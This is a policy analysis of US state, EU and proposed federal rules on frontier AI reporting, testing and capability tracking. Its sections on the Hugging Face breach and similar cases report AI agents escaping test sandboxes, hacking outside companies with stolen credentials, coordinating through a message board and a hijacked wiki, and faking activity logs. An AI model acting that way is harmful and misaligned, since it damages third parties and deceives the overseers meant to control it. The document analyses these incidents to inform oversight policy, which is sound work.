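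The developer must also publish a report when it releases a new or substantially changed model. A smaller frontier developer only has to give basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses. A large one must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, include the results, and say how far outsiders took part. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through a weapon, a crime or cyberattack that a model carries out unsupervised, or a model evading control. A developer would not have to report that its model was very good at mathematics unless the skill had some bearing on one of those dangers.

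Developers send the quarterly summaries on internal use to the Office of Emergency Services in confidence, and the office may be unable to share them. The Act lets it pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but does not mention the summaries. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) calls this kind of restriction confusing, since these assessments are among the most likely sources of information about national security. It also points out that if companies must report whatever assessments they make, but no rule sets how thorough those must be, they have a reason to make fewer or weaker ones.

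The state attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. But the state has no routine way of finding violations, according to ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), so enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions.

### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. It is much closer to California's law than the earlier text was, and the statement of intent on the New York State Senate's page for the bill matches California's almost word for word. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' required frameworks and release reports as identical.

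New York's law differs from California's mostly in its administration. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. New York's reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by large developers. Before developing or operating a frontier model in the state, a large developer must also file a statement identifying itself and, if it is privately held, its owners, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. The statement would identify Alder's developer without describing Alder itself. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The original Act set them ten times higher, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026).

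IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* notes that the new office can also write rules to implement the Act. This could be the most important difference, because the office might be able to ask for more detailed reports without a new law.

Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. Zhang (2026), writing for the Chinese site Huxiu, notes that the law mentions development as well as deployment, although the main disclosure duties still begin at deployment. Officials would learn about unreleased models indirectly, through assessments of internal use and the audits.

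### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places special duties on providers that put general-purpose models "with systemic risk" on the European market, wherever the provider is based. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. The European Commission can also designate other models, and its guidance mentions a model's autonomy and use of tools as possible reasons.

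A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Most leading developers follow a code of practice to show that they comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show compliance another way. Under the code's safety chapter, a signatory writes a framework and gives the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time it goes on the market. The report must cover four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

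The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) points out that California makes developers publish their reports, whereas the EU has them report to regulators. Outsiders therefore learn more under California's law, and officials probably learn more under the EU's. The EU's AI Office can also demand further documents and, in some circumstances, test a model itself, which no state office can do under SB 53.

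The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Supplying incomplete information can also lead to a fine (The Next Web, *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*).

The phrase "on the market" is the weak point, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before it markets them. Alder's developer should have told the Commission about the model around the start of training in January if it meant to sell it in Europe, but if it meant to keep Alder for its own use, it could argue that it did not have to report anything.

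| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 | EU: AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from 2028 | Fines possible since August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Frontier developers, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | Much the same as California | Frontier developers; audits for large ones | Providers of models with systemic risk on the EU market |
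| Capability information | Own thresholds, and summaries of own risk assessments | Same as California | Own framework and disclosures | Own evaluations, covering four common risks |
| Internal use | In the framework, and in summaries every three months | In the framework | In assessments and, indirectly, audits | Doubtful if the model never goes on the market |
| Who receives it | The public; the Office of Emergency Services for internal use | The public and a new state office | The public and the state | The AI Office |
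| When | At release, and quarterly for internal use | At release | At release, and yearly for audits | When a model reaches the threshold, and by market launch |
| Results on common tests | Not required | Not required | Not required | No common list of tests so far |

### Frameworks and common tests

A developer required to publish a framework must explain how it will look for danger, but officials can't use that explanation to compare how well different companies' models hack. They could make that comparison if every developer had to run the same tests, such as a set of 50 hacking exercises, with the same tools and report the scores.

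On capabilities, SB 53 imposes almost entirely the first kind of duty. The results a large developer summarises at release come from assessments under its own framework, and the internal-use summaries cover whatever assessments the company has made. New York copies this arrangement. The California legislature's findings called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The Act made reporting mandatory, and the ban on materially false or misleading statements may help keep developers honest, but it did little to standardise the measurements.

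The EU comes closer, because Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools" that reflect the state of the art. The code of practice also sets requirements for the quality of testing, including elicitation, but signatories still choose most of their tests and define their own risk tiers.

There is a good argument for letting developers choose the tests. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) considers compulsory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. A statute that named SWE-bench Verified in 2025 would have needed amending within months. A legislature could avoid this by authorizing an office to choose and replace the tests, but none of the three states has clearly done so.

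### The breach of Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only way out was an internal service for fetching software packages. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found an unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data, might have the answers to the test, and broke in using stolen credentials and other methods.

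About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found a message board agents were using to communicate, and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI said the attackers were its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

California did not require a report of the breach. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that it "did not meet the threshold". SB 53, the state's law, defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and three require actual harm, such as an injury or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer, which counts only if it happens outside a test meant to provoke deception and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

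The law exempts only evaluations designed to see whether a model will deceive its developer, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. The exemption is therefore narrower than KQED suggested when it reported that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think the breach arguably passes this part of the definition. They were less sure about deception, because in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. Their report makes deception much easier to argue, but it came after Snow had given the state's answer.

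The hardest requirement to meet is the increase in catastrophic risk. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited, so a lawyer could reasonably argue that the breach was far from causing 50 deaths. But one could also argue that models that can break out of a leading developer's network and attack another company are exactly what the legislature was worried about. It is odd for a reporting duty to depend on a question that officials could answer properly only after reading a detailed report. New York and Illinois define an incident the same way, so the same problem would have arisen under their laws.

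Even a compulsory report might not have told California much. SB 53 requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. An official would also want to know how strong the sandbox was, what instructions the models had and how long OpenAI took to notice. METR and Redwood answered some of these questions because OpenAI gave them access. But OpenAI let them examine only 18 days of activity, although it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well its safeguards had worked.

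OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the breach was reportable under the AI Act, but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI had signed the code of practice, which gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, even if nobody is hurt. The outcomes probably differed mainly because a break-in alone can count as a serious incident in Europe, while California also requires an injury, vast damage or evidence of increased catastrophic risk.

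OpenAI had already released GPT-5.6 Sol, as Chamberlain Hrdlicka's *The Hugging Face Breach* notes, so at least one of the models in the attack was on the market. OpenAI said the unreleased model was chiefly responsible. If that model had acted alone, the company would have had a better argument that the EU duty didn't apply. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the case had raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. A rule meant to catch dangerous models shouldn't depend on whether a weaker, released model was in the same test.

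The EU's powers were more useful afterwards. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office decided that the documents the two companies had volunteered were not enough, and sent them requests for information about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced his own investigation. But GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the EU doesn't require independent investigations of incidents or require developers to routinely share the lessons with each other.

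### Similar cases

Anthropic and Meta reported similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's disclosure, and none of them triggered SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had also entered real companies' systems during tests (The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026).

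Anthropic eventually described four incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found that the models had acted recklessly but had not tried to conceal anything. California's fourth category requires deception, so it would not apply to these break-ins, however serious they were.

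OpenAI's other cases show that the limits of the EU's reporting duty are also unclear. In one, its agents took over a disused German wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts, mostly to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered this, not OpenAI or the AI Office. OpenAI filed an incident report, but the Commission wouldn't say when, so outsiders can't judge whether it met the Act's requirement to report "without undue delay". In the "RubyGems" incident, OpenAI filed no formal report, though the AI Office knew of the case and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

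Officials and the public heard about these cases from victims, researchers, government testers and the companies' own announcements. For capability tracking, that is the most worrying feature of the cases. GovAI recommends compulsory reports of near misses and of incidents during training, testing and internal use, which would give officials an earlier sign of what unreleased models can do.

### The first year of SB 53

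The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* on 10 November 2026. The report describes SB 53 as a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check what they say. The law has already inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois, and Carnegie considers it a critical first step. But Carnegie says California still needs to strengthen independent evaluation, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research.

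Carnegie's support is not surprising, since its lead writer, Scott Singer, also helped write the California report that first proposed this approach. Its list of what is missing is therefore more informative than its praise. After a year, the "trust" half of California's bargain has produced published frameworks and release reports, but the "verify" half has produced rather little. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. The state's first annual summary of incidents is not due until 2027, and it will be anonymised.

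*California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes two new California laws, one that creates government-credentialed auditors and another that sets up a register of AI auditors from 2029. Neither requires a developer to hire an auditor. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies to recommend, by 16 November, whether to make independent verification compulsory and whether to widen incident reporting. OpenAI, which opposed a stricter bill in 2024, now wants SB 53 strengthened.

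Other critics think the states already require too much reporting, or at least too much duplicate reporting. The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), calls the RAISE Act "another unique state standard". A company with one serious incident could soon have to report it to three states on different forms, and possibly to the European Union, while its staff were still trying to contain it. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who opposed the 2024 bill, stood by that decision after the breach, and Khanna argued that federal regulation would be better.

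The complaint is fair about incidents but weaker about capabilities. A developer can use much the same framework and release report in California and New York, and meeting New York's 72-hour deadline also meets California's. SB 53 lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reports, if one ever exists. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the state laws share core priorities with each other and with international approaches. The bigger drawback for tracking capabilities is that several offices may soon receive much the same documents from Alder's developer, and none will be able to tell from them whether Alder is ahead of its rivals.

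## Who has proposed a central body, and what would it do?

An office would have to collect evidence on Alder and all its rivals to tell whether Alder is ahead. Researchers have been designing such bodies since 2021, and in 2026 OpenAI and several members of Congress proposed American ones. The early designs gave the body little or no power over companies. Most of the recent proposals would give it a lot, but officials would use that power mainly when a company was about to release a model. None of the American bills had become law by early December 2026.

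### Designs for collecting information

In 2021, Whittlestone and Clark proposed that governments track AI research, the spread of AI through the economy and the harm that products were already doing, as well as the best models. Their suggested pilot projects included competitions to find weaknesses in widely used vision systems, and a record of who controls the computing power, data and talent that progress depends on. Outside groups could do some of the technical work, but government staff would set the goals and keep the data and search tools. Whittlestone and Clark expected this to produce a group of officials who understood the technology and could advise the rest of government.

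Whittlestone and Clark's best precedent is a 2019 test of more than 100 facial recognition systems from a range of companies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that now houses CAISI, ran the test and found that performance differed significantly between demographic groups. It published about 1,200 pages of technical analysis in addition to its main report. Nothing like that exists for frontier models. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to run such tests continuously, but a government with only a customer's access can test only the models that companies sell.

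They also predicted that if governments didn't build this capacity, officials would know less and less compared with companies, be surprised by new products, and make hurried, badly informed laws. Industry would pay for measurements that suited its own commercial interests. The prediction about officials describes 2026 quite well. The one about industry is only half right, because companies do most of the testing, but the British government has built a serious tester of its own, and METR takes no payment from Anthropic.

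GovAI's voluntary pilot for Britain went further than customer access, because developers could submit their own capability evaluations. But Alder's developer could have submitted only the reassuring ones.

*The Case for a Global AI Observatory* (Mulgan, Malone and colleagues, 2023) proposes a worldwide body modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments. The observatory would keep a database of incidents and a register of the most important AI systems, and publish a yearly report on the state of AI. It would inform governments and leave regulation to them, so it could not itself compel companies to take part. The *International AI Safety Report* now does much of the reviewing, but no international body keeps such a register.

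*AI Model Registries* (2024), by McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, proposes that each country keep a compulsory register of frontier models. It would list each model's architecture, size, training data and computation, and perhaps the results of evaluations. Governments would enforce registration mainly by barring other businesses from using unregistered models, rather than by fines, so a developer that didn't register would lose its customers. This would have much less effect on a company that kept its best model for its own use. A register would also show change over time only if developers had to update their entries.

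### A compulsory test with no power to block

On 2 June 2026, the day Trump signed his voluntary testing order, OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint for a federal law that would create a compulsory system with CAISI at its centre. Congress would make CAISI permanent, give it enough money and let it hire technical staff quickly at competitive pay. Its director would report to the commerce secretary or another senior cabinet member, and its staff would have access to classified computers.

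Once CAISI had the people and equipment, developers would have to let it evaluate the most capable models before public release. CAISI would test each model's abilities and safeguards and recommend improvements, but only the developer could decide whether to release it. The developer would then publish CAISI's findings and its own response to them. This would give outsiders a government test result for every leading model on the market, which they lack today.

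The record would be incomplete, though. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty, whatever the reason for the delay. CAISI would be most likely to miss deadlines when several companies released models at once, which is also when a comparison would be most useful. The duty also applies before "public release", which Claude Mythos Preview never had, so on a literal reading Anthropic could have given that model to its partners without any compulsory test.

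OpenAI recognised part of this problem, writing in the blueprint that "deployment-triggered evaluations alone may not provide governments with sufficient visibility" into how capabilities change. It therefore proposed to also require periodic assessments of developers above certain capability thresholds, carried out by CAISI-certified private organisations. The first priorities would include highly capable models in internal use, the security of frontier models and progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. Developers would also share their own measurements of self-improvement with CAISI, and the assessors would check these using methods developed by CAISI.

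This second duty is closer to an observatory than most of what Congress has considered since, because it is compulsory, its findings go to one office, and it doesn't depend on a release. If the assessors came often enough, they would see Alder in May, when staff started using it, or soon afterwards. But "periodic" could mean every three months or every two years. The blueprint also sends these findings to CAISI but requires the release-test findings to be public, so outsiders would still learn most about models they could already buy.

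OpenAI has an obvious interest in what its blueprint proposes. The blueprint asks Congress to override state laws on the same risks once a full federal system exists, which would spare the company from dealing with several state offices. It also limits incident reports to deployed models, and a few weeks after it was published, an unreleased OpenAI model was chiefly responsible for the breach of Hugging Face. Even so, a leading developer argued in public that testing models at release would leave the government knowing too little, and that argument is hard to dismiss as self-serving.

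OpenAI may no longer want to leave release decisions to developers. The request to Congress described earlier includes evaluations that models must pass before deployment, and someone would need the power to act if a model failed.

### Monitoring AI research automation

The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act has the narrowest subject of the American bills, and probably the most important one for an observatory. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, it would direct CAISI to monitor trends in how well AI systems can research and develop later models on their own. The bill responds to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

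Governments would need this information before they could agree on any such pace. But the bill gives CAISI the duty to monitor and appears to leave developers' participation voluntary. CAISI could therefore miss the companies with the most automated research, whose figures would matter most. A bill like this could still be useful, because CAISI would have to settle on a way to measure research automation before anyone could make reporting compulsory.

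The draft Great American AI Act also included a voluntary federal programme for testing models. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* adds that the draft would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years. That is a poor exchange for capability tracking, since California's disclosures are compulsory.

### Licensed verifiers

The FRONTIER Act gives most of the checking to independent verification organisations, private bodies licensed by the government to examine AI developers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that two Republican representatives, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, proposed the bill on 23 July. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was one of its original co-sponsors. OpenAI endorsed it in September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent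 audits of AI models*. Trahan has since revised the bill, but the July version still shows in detail how such a system might work.

Its central figure would be a new official in the Commerce Department, the under secretary for AI security. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, this official would write the detailed rules, receive incident reports, keep a public register of developers and license the verifiers. Developers' duties would increase with their size. All frontier developers would have to publish a report on each new model, including its capabilities, when they deployed it. Large ones would also need a safety framework and an annual independent audit, and would have to report catastrophic risks from their models, including risks from internal use. The very largest would have to hire a licensed verifier for "ongoing assessment".

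That last requirement would let someone outside the company follow a model like Alder from the start. The verifier could see unredacted records "at any time", so it could read the April test results that month. If it decided the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary. A developer that broke the verification rules could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. Withholding a set of test records for a month could cost about $30 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California.

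But the verifier's main job would be to judge safeguards. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines an assessment as a review of whether a company's framework, governance, risk monitoring and mitigation are adequate. They are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A verifier would have to learn a good deal about Alder's abilities to judge this, but its conclusion could stay the same for two years while those abilities grew enormously, as long as the safeguards kept up.

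Comparing companies would also be difficult. To get a licence, a verifier must submit a plan with the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use, so two verifiers might test Alder and a rival in ways that an official couldn't compare. But the U.S. House of Representatives text requires the under secretary to set minimum requirements for assessments. The under secretary could include a common set of tests in them, which might fix the problem without another law.

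One well-designed rule would require the under secretary to revoke a verifier's licence if changes in technology had made the verifier's methods obsolete, so no verifier could keep relying on an old benchmark that every model passes. A verifier would also lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the failure and the developer hadn't acted on its advice. These rules would give verifiers good reason to look hard for failures, put their doubts in writing and change their tests often. Results would stay comparable over time only if verifiers ran the old and new tests side by side for a while.

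The commerce secretary could act on a verifier's warning by suspending or restricting a model's development, deployment or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new written finding. The Office of Rep. Trahan says each order must state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and the developer could get a quick hearing where the secretary would have to justify it. Anthropic had none of these protections in June, when it received a letter that gave no details of the security concern. The July bill would also make these orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. It is less clear whether that would stop officials from using export controls and giving another reason.

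The July version would have seriously harmed tracking, because it barred states from imposing their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for frontier AI. The Office of Rep. Trahan names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of its targets. It would probably have ended California's quarterly summaries on internal use. The federal duty to report catastrophic risk also covers internal use, but a company could interpret it as requiring no report until the company had found a danger.

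Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on 19 November and promised the full text later, Targeted News Service reported. The revised bill no longer overrides stronger state laws, according to Hashim and colleagues. It still relies on verification organisations. It sets no binding federal safety standards and is the least prescriptive of the three main bills under discussion. Obernolte is not formally attached to the new version, though Trahan has said they are still talking. Dropping the override is good for the state reporting systems, but it may have lost the bill its most important Republican supporter.

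### Permission to release

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on verification organisations, but it gives the government much more control over release. Schiff (2026) had suggested something a little different in a September newsletter, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. He praised the idea of putting "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies to evaluate and report risks, and argued that a law should require this of every company. Such monitors could have watched Alder for months before its release.

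The bill that Schiff announced on 3 December, in a statement carried by Targeted News Service, would make developers of advanced models get approval before releasing them. A licensing office would build up valuable records, since it would see every advanced model before release, and it could compare Alder with its rivals if it asked all of them for the same tests. But it would have less reason to make such comparisons than an observatory would, because its staff would have to decide whether one particular model was safe enough to release, probably against a deadline and under pressure from its developer.

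Proposals to control models at release are older than this and come from both parties. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a compulsory testing programme in the Department of Energy. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers above a computing threshold would have had to submit models before putting them on the market. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft of September 2026 included a power to block unsafe models and would also have overridden state AI laws.

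A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers leaked in October. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now.

### Government evaluators inside the companies

The SAFE AI Act is the most ambitious of the bills. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December, Targeted News Service reported. It is the only one of the three main bills with support from both parties, as Maloy is a Republican. The bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger, according to the sponsors' statement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release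 Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). States could still pass stronger laws.

According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. Alder's compulsory test would move from the summer to April or early May, before staff could start using Alder. No other American bill sets such an early fixed point for a government test. The draft would also give officials the inside access that Taylor said American testers had lacked.

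The models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also require companies to keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the resources used for frontier models, and to maintain specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that CAISI could use this power to effectively ban fully automated AI research.

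CAISI would need something much like an observatory to use that power. If it told Alder's developer that its models' time horizon could no more than double each year, it would need a measure of the horizon that everyone accepted, enough tests to notice a breach before the year was over, and access to unreleased models. It would probably want the same figures from competitors too, so that no company had grounds to complain that its limit was stricter than the others'. The draft is therefore the proposal most likely to produce regular measurements, though its sponsors present it as a safety law.

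Most of the bill would not take effect for 18 months, although the emergency power would start almost at once. If Congress passed it in January 2027, the main duties would begin in the middle of 2028. Alder took about eight months from the start of training to public release, so its developer could release two more generations of models in that time. If the time horizon doubled every 89 days, as METR estimated in January, it would grow roughly 70-fold in 18 months. This is not a forecast, but it gives an idea of how much models could improve before the first compulsory test. A duty to hand over existing test results could start much sooner than a programme of resident evaluators, because it would need fewer staff.

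### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Central? | Compulsory? | Continuous? | What triggers observation | Who tests | What can follow from a result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whittlestone and Clark (2021) | Yes, in each country | No | Yes | Regular collection, mostly on products and published research | Government, with outside help | Better-informed policy |
| GovAI's British pilot | Yes | No | Partly | A new model, before and during deployment | Developers | No direct power |
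| Global AI Observatory (2023) | Yes, worldwide | No | Yes, with a yearly report | Regular collection | Others; the observatory compiles | Advice to governments |
| Model registries (2024) | Yes, in each country | Yes | Only with regular updates | Registration of a model | Mainly developers | A ban on others' use of unregistered models; fines |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Yes | Yes | Partly | Public release, plus periodic assessments | CAISI and certified assessors | Recommendations and publication, but no block |
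| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Yes | Apparently not | Yes | Continuing monitoring of AI research automation | CAISI | Information for policymakers |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Reports yes, testing no | Yes | For the largest developers | Deployment, yearly audits and ongoing assessment | Developers and licensed verifiers | Emergency orders lasting up to 90 days, renewable |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Reports yes, testing no | Yes | Depends on the final text | An evaluation regime that the new regulator sets up | Verification organisations | A block on dangerous models |
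| MONITOR Act | Decisions yes, testing no | Yes | Mainly at release | A request to release a model | Verification organisations | Refusal of permission |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Yes | Yes | Partly | Internal or external deployment | Government evaluators inside companies | A block, an emergency halt or limits on growth |

None of these proposals clearly has all three properties and also produces a public record of capability. The early designs would have published a great deal, but only the registries would have required developers to take part. The later ones would give officials access to the companies and use most of their findings to make decisions about individual models. OpenAI's periodic assessments and the FRONTIER Act's ongoing ones come closest to continuous observation. The findings from OpenAI's assessments would go to CAISI, while the FRONTIER Act's verifiers would examine whether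 safeguards are adequate.

### The difference between an examiner and an observatory

An observatory would measure how capable a model is, while an examiner only needs to know whether it passes. Suppose a law banned the release of any model that could complete more than half of a set of dangerous hacking tasks. Alder completes 15% of them and its successor completes 45%, so the examiner approves both. The public sees two approvals and may conclude that little has changed. An observatory would report that the success rate had tripled, giving officials some warning that the next model could well exceed the limit.

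The examiner would have the two scores and could publish them. Frontier models come out so often that tests at release would provide plenty of data. If an examiner gave every model a common set of tests, kept some of the tasks the same from year to year and published the results, it would do most of an observatory's work for models on the market. This would be a small addition to the FRONTIER or SAFE AI bills, and it might cost very little compared with the testing.

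It would help less with models inside companies, because these can change after a test. The SAFE AI draft's resident evaluators might notice such changes, but only if they kept working after the test that precedes internal deployment.

Publication is harder to add than a set of common tests, because some results would help attackers. The July FRONTIER Act would make public only the companies' own reports, redacted audits and a register of developers. Neither the audits nor the register would show what Alder could do. UK AISI publishes trends but holds back the details of high-risk tasks, a reasonable compromise that an American body could adopt. The advocacy group ARI and the Institute for Progress, a think tank, have also suggested what developers should report.

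A central body could instead oversee the evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes one that would accredit and fund evaluators and protect their independence. It argues that safety claims rest entirely on the companies' own evaluations or on outside testers the companies have chosen. "Entirely" is too strong, given the work of UK AISI and the independent benchmarkers, but the complaint applies well to the FRONTIER Act, under which the largest developers would choose and hire their own verifiers. A clearinghouse would make outside results more trustworthy, but to make them comparable, it would also have to get evaluators to agree on some common tests.

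Politicians understandably prefer examiners. After a summer in which several companies' models broke into other people's systems, the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs complained that the companies "write their own rules", and a new office that only published charts would do little to address that complaint. But the power to block a model is much less useful to an official who learns about the model late, so the two kinds of body depend on each other more than the bills suggest.

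Congress still has time to change the designs because it has been slow to pass AI bills. Eleven cleared House committees in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills that haven't passed when the present Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Beyer has invited experts to comment on the SAFE AI Act before its introduction, and the final FRONTIER text was still pending in late November. Either could still require common tests and published trends.

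## Which developers and models would have to be covered?

A compulsory observatory needs a coverage threshold above which a developer has to take part. If the threshold is too low, a small office will receive many reports from companies whose models are nowhere near the frontier. If it is too high, or measures the wrong thing, a leading developer can stay out. American states and the EU have based their thresholds mainly on the computation used for training. Legislators could also use a company's spending on AI research, its revenue, or what its models can do in tests. Developers abroad are harder to cover, because some have little reason to obey another country's law.

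### The computation used in training

CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* explains that, for models of a given type, more training computation usually means more ability. Training computation is also fairly easy to define, measure and verify, and a high threshold automatically exempts small developers. Bommasani and colleagues add that a company can estimate the amount before it develops the model, and that data centre operators may be able to check it. Early estimates would be a big advantage for an observatory, because officials could start asking about a model months before there was anything to test.

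A standard approximation is:

training computation ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the pieces of text that a model learns from. Active parameters are the ones it uses for each token, which in many current designs are a fraction of the total. The 6 is the sum of about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four to work out how to improve it.

Suppose Birch, a rival of Alder, has 500 billion active parameters and is pre-trained on 30 trillion tokens. Its pre-training takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations, 10% below the threshold of 10^26 in California, New York and Illinois.

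Birch's developer then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and learns from them. Writing takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and learning takes about six. If Birch writes and learns from 3 trillion tokens, this adds 8 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which brings the total to 1.02 × 10^26 and puts Birch over the threshold. If only the learning counts, this adds 9 × 10^24 operations, and the total is 9.9 × 10^25, just under the threshold.

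These invented figures are not extreme. Reinforcement learning makes up about 12% of Birch's total, and Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, reported that industry observers put all training after pre-training at 10 to 20%. The usual estimate was about 1% when legislators first proposed such thresholds. Ball and Ramakrishnan also list other questions a law would have to settle, including whether to count the computation used to write artificial training data, and whether to count the repeated part twice when a run fails and engineers restart it from an earlier snapshot. States could answer differently, and a company near the threshold would have a reason to choose the lowest figure it could defend.

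*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes counting all of a project's computation, including repeated and abandoned work, except work done only to reduce risks to society. It would also require an itemised account. The exception gives companies a sensible incentive to reduce those risks, but officials may find it hard to separate such work from training that also makes the model more useful.

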